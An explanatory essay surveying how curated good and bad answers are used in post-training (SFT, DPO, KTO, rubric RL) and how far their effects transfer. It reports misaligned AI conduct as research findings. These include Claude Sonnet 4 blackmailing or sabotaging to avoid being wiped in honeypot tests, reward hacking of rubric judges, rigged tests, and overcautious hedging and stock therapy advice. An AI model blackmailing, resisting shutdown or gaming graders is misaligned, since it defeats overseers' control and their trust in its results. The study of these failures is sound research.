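# Training language models on good and bad answers in specific domains, and how far the effect transfers

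## What are curated good and bad answers, and what would it mean for them to generalise?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token by how likely it is to follow the text so far. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it may continue a request instead of fulfilling it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI, a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments instead of the story.

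The second stage, post-training, turns this model that continues text into one that answers questions. It takes much less computation than pretraining. The largest post-training run that Ouyang and colleagues describe used 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computing work), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

Much of post-training relies on curated answers. Curators first decide what a response to a given question should do. An answer is good if it meets that standard and bad if it doesn't, so the labels depend on who set the standard. These answers are used in training in three ways.

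- Answers to imitate. The developer supplies questions with good answers, and training adjusts the parameters until the model is more likely to write those answers itself. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Bad answers normally stay out, though experimenters sometimes train on them deliberately, and the result can be bad behaviour far beyond the original subject (emergent misalignment).
- Preference pairs. Each question comes with a better and a worse answer. Training either favours the better one directly or first fits a second model, a reward model, that predicts which of two answers people would prefer.
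- Scored answers. The model writes its own attempts, something grades them, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The grader can be a reward model, or a language model that checks each attempt against a written rubric. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, attach to every training conversation a description of what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid, so nobody has to write the good answer out.

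No collection of curated answers covers everything users will ask. Ouyang and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task. So a developer who pays for a thousand good answers about health is mostly paying for their effect on the model's answers to other questions. In this example health is the domain, meaning the subject area or kind of request that the training questions come from. Transfer is a change in the model's behaviour outside that domain.

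### One item, four possible lessons

Suppose a collection of health questions includes one from a user who has taken an antidepressant for a year, feels well, and wants to stop today. A good answer might be: "Please don't stop all at once. Coming off this kind of medicine suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and agitation, and the depression can return. Ask your prescriber for a plan that lowers the dose in steps. I can't suggest a pace without knowing the drug and the dose." A bad answer might be: "If you feel well, you don't need it any more. Stop today. Any side effects will pass in a day or two."

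Suppose the model reliably gives the good answer after training on many such items. We can find out what it has learned by asking it a different question. For example, a technician at a water plant wants to install new firmware (the software built into a device) on 400 pump controllers tonight, and a failed installation can leave a controller dead. Jagadeesh and colleagues list safe medication withdrawal and the staging of a risky firmware update as two instances of one trait, "downside-aware planning".

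| What the model may have learned | What it would do about the firmware |
|---|---|
| A local fact: taper this medicine | Whatever it did before training, perhaps a script that updates all 400 controllers at once |
| A rule: stage any step that is hard to reverse | Update one controller, check it, keep the old version ready, then proceed in batches |
| A character: be careful and honest | The same staging, plus a plain statement that it doesn't know whether these controllers can return to the old version |
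| A surface habit: hedge when medicine comes up | No change, since medicine hasn't come up. If the cue is looser (anything that sounds risky), a line about consulting an engineer, followed by the same script |

All four lessons produce the good answer to the antidepressant question, so a high score on the training items, or on a fresh batch of similar ones, can't distinguish them. The firmware question distinguishes some of them, but it can't separate the local fact from the narrow version of the habit, because both predict no change. A test for those two is to ask a harmless medical question, such as whether to take a vitamin tablet with food, and see whether the model adds excessive warnings. Staging alone doesn't separate the rule from the character either. A better test of character is to ask the model to write up the pump tests, which involves no irreversible step, and see whether it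 reports an assumed result as a measured one. Real training may well leave some mixture of the four.

### Four kinds of distance

A test can differ from the training data in several ways at once, so "Does it generalise?" is too coarse a question. Four of these differences matter here.

The nearest test of generalisation uses new questions in the same domain, such as one about a different drug or one from a daughter asking on her father's behalf. The next test uses questions from a new domain, as in the firmware example.

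The format can also change. Suppose the model works as an agent, meaning it acts through software tools, and has permission to install the firmware itself instead of giving advice. Nobody asks it whether to stage the update. Whether it behaves well now depends on which command it issues first, and the training data contained no commands.

Finally, the test can cover a new kind of failure. The antidepressant items penalise recklessness, but a test could instead cover deception or reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success without doing the task, for example by rigging a software test so that it passes.

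These distances don't give a fixed measure of how far an effect has transferred. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of one model's standard RL training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour, then tested the model on benchmarks that differed from those conversations in domain, format, type of failure and grader. These benchmarks look far from health advice, but they concede that a test for cheating in code and a test for truthfulness may both depend on one underlying tendency towards honesty, in which case the distance is actually short. They treat this possibility as part of their hypothesis. That seems logically right to me, because how far apart two situations are for a model depends on what the model has learned, which is what they are investigating.

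### How small curated sets got their reputation

In June 2021, Solaiman and Dennison reported work at OpenAI on changing GPT-3's behaviour with 80 questions and answers, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive topics, wrote a position on each, and hired a professional writer to produce answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects such as history and technology, and only ten were on topics where GPT-3 had done badly. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) gives the size of the whole set as about 120 kilobytes, or roughly one five-millionth of GPT-3's training text.

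To test whether any well-written prose would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that took no particular stance. On an automatic measure of toxicity, the controls landed between the original models and the values-targeted ones, so good prose alone helped a little, but less than the chosen content. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each response, also favoured the values-targeted models, and the advantage grew with model size. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training set.

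Solaiman and Dennison were surprised that so little data had such a large effect. They speculated that the model was extrapolating from similar text in its pretraining data, and that almost any position could be taught this way. The measured gains were more modest. On a five-point scale of agreement with the intended position, the average rose from 2.98 to 3.40 for questions about sexual activity and from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. The rated test questions also kept the question-and-answer format of the training set, so the result covers new questions and new topics but not new formats. The ratings measured agreement with positions that PALMS itself had set. Its position on health was not to diagnose or to advise on treatment, which might rule out even the good answer about the antidepressant above. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflict in GPT-3,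 later counted small targeted datasets among the promising options, while noting how much labour and money they take.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the InstructGPT family of models the next year, on a larger scale. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked model outputs. Training used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model, and another 31,000, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Many readers concluded that a modest amount of human feedback could improve a model more than a hundredfold increase in size.

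InstructGPT also showed a hint of transfer. It could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, though both were a tiny minority of its fine-tuning data. The evidence was a handful of selected prompts, with no count of how often it succeeded, and the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. Some of what it learned transferred badly or was wrong to begin with. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so contractors rewarded hedging and the reward model picked that up. This hedging is an example, in a real system, of the surface habits in the table. InstructGPT also tended to accept the false premises of questions such as why it is important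 to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of such questions in training.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took nearly the opposite approach to curation. They let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied set of judgements would work as well as a smaller, carefully checked one. Workers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, producing about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Although workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, the resulting assistants were more helpful and less harmful, and the larger models lost almost nothing on standard tests of ability.

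So noisy data in bulk could work. But two of their findings complicate the idea that good behaviour simply spreads. A reward model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, so what it learned from one collection misled it on the next. And early versions of the assistant urged therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they had collected the harmlessness data. Workers were trying to provoke the model, so they picked the *more harmful* reply, and the conversation continued from there. Beyond the first turn, the data therefore contained no examples of a skilled response to a harmful request. The model could learn only what to avoid, and it could often avoid it by using a stock phrase.

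*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly from Meta, makes the strongest case for small training sets. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, by imitation alone. Three-quarters of the examples came from forums such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human judges rated the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In follow-up tests on a smaller model, using up to sixteen times as much data did not improve the answers, but filtering the data for quality and using more varied questions did.

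Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If that is right, a few good examples should have a large effect.

LIMA's small training set fell short in two areas. It had no conversations of more than one turn, and in 6 of 10 live chats the model failed to follow the user within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues in this new format cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. With 13 safety examples in its training set, the model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it did worse when the bad intent was only implied. When a user planned to slip something into a barking dog's food, it recommended a sedating antihistamine and began to give dosing guidelines.

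Later papers still repeat the slogan despite these caveats. *ABC Align* (2024), which adapts models to a media organisation's principles, cites LIMA for the view that alignment needs samples "numbering in the thousands instead of trillions". *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, teaches the slogan as a lesson in choosing a few good and varied examples.

Part of LIMA's success may come from how people and model judges compare answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 school maths problems. With GPT-4o as the judge, the LIMA-style model won more of the comparisons on maths questions, even though it got many answers wrong. If a judge rewards presentation, training that improves only presentation will seem to have improved the substance of the answers too.

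The superficial alignment hypothesis was vague about what counts as "knowledge" or "format". *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) recasts the dispute as whether post-training makes existing behaviours more likely or adds new ones, and argues that both imitation and RL can do either. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the hypothesis measurable by defining it in terms of the length of the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a chosen score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance, which supports the idea that adaptation can take very little information. They studied mathematics, translation and instruction following, and did not measure how much information it takes to make a model careful or honest.

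## How does each training method use good and bad answers?

Training methods can use the same antidepressant item as text to copy, as one half of a pair, or as the basis of a marking scheme. Each use changes the model's probabilities differently, and so affects which of the four lessons the model is likely to learn.

All the methods below change the probability that a model writes exactly the answer $y$ to a question $x$. We write this probability as $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a number called the loss, or to raise a number called the reward.

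### Copying good answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$D$ is the collection of questions with good answers, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Logarithms are natural. If the good answer begins "Please don't" and the model gives "don't" a probability of 0.5 after "Please", that token adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

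No bad answer appears in the formula. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the good token lowers the others as a group, but the formula doesn't determine whether "Stop today" loses more probability than a harmless rewording. It also gives every token equal weight, so "Please" counts as much as "don't", and a model can lower its loss quite a lot by learning the tone.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the first of these gaps. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the correct answers to 6,615 school science questions. This training made the correct answers to new questions more likely, but made plausible wrong answers only slightly less likely. Accuracy rose from 60% to 66%.

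### Turning a bad draft into a good answer

SFT needs someone to write the good answers. Anthropic's early data had no examples of a skilled reply to a harmful request, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, found a way to manufacture them:

1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It names an app that will do the job.
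2. The researchers ask the same model to criticise its reply against a written principle. It replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask for a rewrite that removes the harmful content. The new version advises against the break-in and mentions the legal risk.
4. They repeat the cycle, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, then pair the original request with the revised answers and use these pairs for SFT.

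The bad draft serves only as a starting point for revisions, and the SFT loss is the same as before. The team made four revisions for each of 182,831 requests and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and when large models were asked to rewrite an answer without a critique, the results scored nearly as well on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, partly because they make the reasoning visible. Successive revisions scored higher on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness.

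In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices were used to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. This made the assistant even less harmful, and it was almost never evasive. Even with written principles, too much of this training made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

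This method is still in use. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a 405-billion-parameter critic to write revised answers for a 7-billion-parameter model, including sets of 500 that each covered only one kind of harmful request.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) includes the bad answer in its loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the older method of fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning.

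The derivation starts from the RL goal: earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT. A number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around. If the best model is the reference model reweighted by reward, then comparing the two models reveals the reward:

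$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which nobody can compute in practice because it sums over every possible answer. Fortunately it cancels. The standard Bradley-Terry model of choice makes the probability that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards, and both answers belong to the same question, so both contain the same $Z(x)$. Write $y_w$ for the good answer (the winner), $y_l$ for the bad one (the loser), and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. The loss for one pair is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference:

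$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the margin between the two answers, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The full loss is the average over all pairs. Training needs no separate reward model and no new text from the model being trained.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is +2 for the good answer in the antidepressant pair and −3 for the bad one. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the good answer and about a twentieth as likely to write the bad one. The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2-(-3)) = 0.5$. The preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the loss was 0.69.

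Suppose the log-ratios are −1 and −6 instead. The difference is still 5, so the margin, the probability and the loss are unchanged. But the good answer is only 37% as likely as under the reference model. The loss depends only on the difference, which the model can increase while both answers become less likely.

### When the good answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They cite half a dozen earlier papers that reported it, by Pal, Tajwar, Pang and others. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test questions as well as on the training pairs.

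The probability that the preferred answer loses moves to other answers. This does no harm if they are other wordings of the same advice, because $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ is the probability of one exact string of words. In one of Razin and colleagues' experiments, training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, mostly in favour of spellings such as "yes". In another, training a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely instead.

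They trace this to how models represent words. A DPO update moves the model along the difference between the representations of the two answers. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of it. The remainder can point towards an unrelated or even opposite meaning.

The same thing happened with a realistic safety dataset. For each unsafe request, Razin and colleagues sampled two replies from a model that already refused most of these requests, and labelled the better reply as preferred. In more than 70% of pairs both replies were refusals, and no label favoured complying over refusing. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and it fell similarly on held-out requests.

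Changing the data helped more than changing the loss. Adding an SFT term for the good answer stopped the fall, but keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar in the model's internal representations raised refusals further. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so a pair that differs by a few decisive words isn't necessarily harmful. Two interchangeable refusals, one of them arbitrarily marked as bad, are more likely to cause trouble. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) changes the loss to limit the influence of the bad answer and guarantee a minimum probability for the good one.

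### What a bad answer adds

A good answer alone doesn't make clear which part of it matters. The antidepressant answer declines to suggest a pace for the taper without knowing the drug and the dose, but a model that copies it may not learn that this is the important part. Adding a near miss isolates that point. Here, the near miss is a bad answer that is just as kind, long and firm about not stopping suddenly, but prescribes a four-week schedule.

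Hamdan and Yuret tested near misses by training two copies of a model, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers, and scoring each option by the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers raised it by less than one. Plausible wrong options worked best, but random text from an unrelated test also helped, raising accuracy to about 70%. They concluded that the model already had the knowledge and that training on wrong answers enabled it to use that knowledge.

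This result comes from multiple-choice tests, and the paired models can't easily write answers of their own. The wrong answers used in training came from the same kind of exam as the test, so the second model may also have learned how examiners phrase wrong options.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which answers matter more for models that do write answers. They varied the quality of either the good or the bad answers while holding the other fixed. Better good answers consistently improved the results, while changing the quality of the bad ones made little difference. They argue that widening the contrast within pairs helps mainly because it tends to bring in better good answers.

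These findings are compatible because Hamdan and Yuret measured how well a model chooses between options, while Pan and colleagues measured the quality of what it writes. Training on an almost correct answer can help a model tell good answers from bad ones, but it can't show the model an answer better than the good one.

Pan and colleagues also show how a bad answer can mislead. If good and bad answers are drawn independently for each question, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

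$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ describe how often each answer turns up among the good and the bad ones. With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10. An answer that is twice as common among the good ones therefore gains a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, over one that is equally common in both. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula makes no distinction between reasons for the imbalance. If the good answers are long and gentle and the bad ones short and curt, length and gentleness will be rewarded along with the medical content.

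Some curators now build their pairs to avoid this. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trains models to extract matching and conflicting statements from two narratives. It makes many of its bad answers by replacing correct items with wrong ones from the same narratives. The good and bad answers then have similar lengths, so length is a poor clue to which is better. If the curators can't make a valid bad answer, they drop the question from the DPO set.

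Close pairs are common in ordinary data too. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that in two popular datasets about half the pairs differ by less than one rating point. Such pairs can hurt plain DPO, and others had proposed discarding them. The paper instead proposes keeping DPO for the clear pairs and using the SFT loss on the difficult ones, so that the model still learns to imitate the good answer without being trained against one that is nearly as good.

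### Single answers with a label

Often nobody has a pair. A user has clicked a thumbs-down, or a reviewer has marked one answer as unsafe. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of how people judge gains and losses inspired it. With the log-ratio $r_\theta(x,y)$ as before, the loss for one labelled answer is

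$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)\right] & \text{if the answer is good}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big)\right] & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. A good answer counts as improved only if its log-ratio exceeds that drift, so raising the log-ratios of all answers together achieves nothing. In this loss, $\beta$ controls how quickly the gains level off. The weights $\lambda_D$ (desirable) and $\lambda_U$ (undesirable) correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. With ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers 10 to 15 times the weight. They suggest weighting bad answers more heavily where avoiding harm matters most.

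KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it still did so with up to 90% of the good answers removed. KTO's loss function flattens at both ends, so answers that are extremely easy or extremely hard for the model have little effect on training. This protects against wrong labels, but it can also keep the model from learning the difficult cases that a curator most wanted to teach.

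KTO doesn't rule out displacement. With $z_0$ set to 0 and both weights set to 1, the two DPO cases above have nearly identical total KTO losses (0.876 and 0.879). In one case, the good and bad answers have log-ratios of +2 and −3, and losses of 0.45 and 0.43. In the other, the log-ratios are −1 and −6, and the losses are 0.52 and 0.35. The good answer's loss rises as that answer becomes less likely, but a fall in the bad answer's likelihood can almost offset the increase. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that both kinds of answer can become less likely if the training steps are too large.

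*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares some of the methods related to DPO and KTO on domains outside the training data.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning with rubrics replaces the written answers with a marking scheme. The health-only run by Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded answers in a similar way. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical procedure. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The model in training then writes 16 answers, and a model judge scores them. In the simplest version the judge marks each item as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share met:

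$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that item and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

A rubric for the antidepressant question might have four items: warn against stopping suddenly (essential), send the user to the prescriber (important), name the withdrawal symptoms (optional), and avoid setting a pace without knowing the drug and dose (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that meets every item except the symptoms one scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. An answer that meets only the symptoms item scores 0.10.

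The update then compares answers to the same question. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm Gunjal and colleagues use, each answer $y_i$ in a group of $G$ gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose four attempts score 0.90, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.10. Their advantages are about +1.1, +0.3, +0.3 and −1.6. Training raises the probability of the first three and lowers that of the last. It works token by token. The token at position $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

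$$u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

and training maximises the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping this ratio to within $\varepsilon$ of 1 removes the incentive for a large jump, and $D_{i,t}$ penalises drift from the reference model.

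The model's own weaker attempts serve as the bad answers, and they change as the model improves. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rubric on that question. Training also can't reward a behaviour the model never tries.

Rubrics written for each question worked better than one generic list applied to every question. Basing the rubrics on reference answers also helped, so a curated good answer is useful even when the model never copies it. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a model trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them.

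Rubric-based training is vulnerable to errors by the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models check the rubric items that a training judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part item, or assumed a claim that the answer didn't state.

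A stronger judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves out important criteria. Even with the stronger judge, models scoring with the rubric rated the trained model higher, while models judging overall quality without it rated the original higher. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Most rubric items check whether something is present, so a model can earn marks by adding material.

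Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in their main evaluation, so some of their measured gain may reflect that judge's mistakes. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging the Judges* that changing only the judge made final scores vary widely. Simply averaging several judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge, but they got better results than that judge by giving confident judges more weight and skipping answers on which the judges disagreed.

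### Whose answers should the model learn from?

RL always trains on text the model has just written, called on-policy data, while SFT and DPO can use text from any source. A stronger model or a human expert will usually write better answers, but the model being trained may almost never produce answers like them.

This causes a problem in DPO, because updates can shrink while the model still almost never gives the good answer. Suppose the reference model gives an expert's answer a probability of one in a trillion, and training raises it to one in a million. The log-ratio is now 13.8. With $\beta=0.1$ and the bad answer unchanged, the preference probability is 0.80, and the weight on further updates has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that describe images, makes this argument in the limit and concludes that the good answers should come from the model itself. When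 the pairs are borrowed, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the good answers, which raises their probability under the reference model.

A model's own answers aren't automatically better for training. If a model never writes a competent reply, sampling it more won't produce one. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that relying too heavily on a model's own text can make DPO unstable.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to maths problems, written either by a stronger model or by a copy of the same model that had already gone through RL. Both sets improved its maths about equally, but the RL-trained copy's solutions transferred better to other reasoning tasks. A mixture with 30% from the stronger model did better than either set alone.

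Another option is to give the model written instructions and train it to behave the same way without them. *PolicyAlign* (2026) does this with a safety policy. In its test on one 7-billion-parameter model, SFT on demonstrations cut compliance with harmless but alarming-looking requests from 94.4% to 81.6%. Self-training from the policy preserved this compliance better.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than imitation?

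In 2025 Chu and colleagues trained models with SFT or RL on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested them with changed rules or surroundings. They concluded that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which became a slogan. Other studies found the same pattern, including one cited in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) in which RL beat SFT by 8 percentage points on unfamiliar medical multiple-choice questions. RL may generalise better because it trains on the model's own text and so changes the model less. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) summarises measurements that support this explanation, including evidence that RL causes less forgetting of earlier skills. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) notes that Chu and colleagues still found SFT necessary as a first step, because it stabilised the output format.

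The replies mostly criticise how SFT was compared with RL. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that plain SFT can equal or beat RL when the data suit it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning and that another influential study trained only briefly. Many comparisons also test whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is different from testing whether it acquires new ones that transfer. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that poor transfer may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of SFT.

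Comparisons of RL and SFT usually train RL on eight attempts per question and SFT on one correct answer. Hou and colleagues instead gave SFT as many correct answers as RL had found, about 39,000, which closed most of the gap on non-maths tasks. When they also trained SFT to imitate about 98,000 incorrect solutions, it matched RL, perhaps because wrong solutions contain many correct steps. With the best mixture of sources, SFT outperformed RL. Larger sets also covered more of the rare solution methods, which Hou and colleagues think is what transfers.

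I find this a convincing case against the slogan, but a weaker case for SFT. In the best mixtures, 70 to 90% of the text came from an RL-trained model, so SFT was partly copying what RL had found. Answer format may also explain some of the measured transfer. After SFT on one solution per question from a stronger model, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing should score around 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model stopped giving its answers in the expected format.

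These experiments are about reasoning, where an answer is right or wrong, and there is less evidence on conduct. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that one set of safety demonstrations helped reasoning models while two others did little or made them worse, and reported that RL was more general. But *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) got much better results on unfamiliar attacks by changing only the example answers used in SFT, from standard refusals to answers built around a safe role. Evidently, the content of the good answer can matter as much as the training method.

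Gunjal and colleagues compared SFT with RL within health: SFT on expert answers scored 20.4% on HealthBench, and rubric RL scored 35.9%. HealthBench grades answers on the same kind of criteria that the RL runs had trained on, and the comparison covers only one domain. Jagadeesh and colleagues did test other domains, but they compared one RL run with another, so their health-only result doesn't show whether SFT on good health answers would have transferred as far.

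## What must a good answer contain for the lesson to carry over?

The good answer to the antidepressant question gives reasons for its advice, but they apply only to that kind of drug. A curator could keep the advice and add a broader reason, such as "Some steps are hard to take back, so take them slowly and check as you go." This reason also applies to the firmware for the 400 pump controllers, so a model that learns from it may be more likely to pick up a rule about irreversible steps than a fact about one medicine.

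Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing people in test scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they compared several kinds of good answers and concluded that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action it demonstrates.

### Refusing the bait was not enough

The main measure is a set of three honeypot evaluations, which are test scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, with senior management's approval, and that he is having an affair. The model fails if it uses the affair to stop him. The other two scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Before the new training,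 Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training data, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on expectations from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

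The researchers first tried training on scenarios structured like the honeypots. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and a model judge removed transcripts in which the assistant took the bait. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens) cut the rate only from 22% to 15%.

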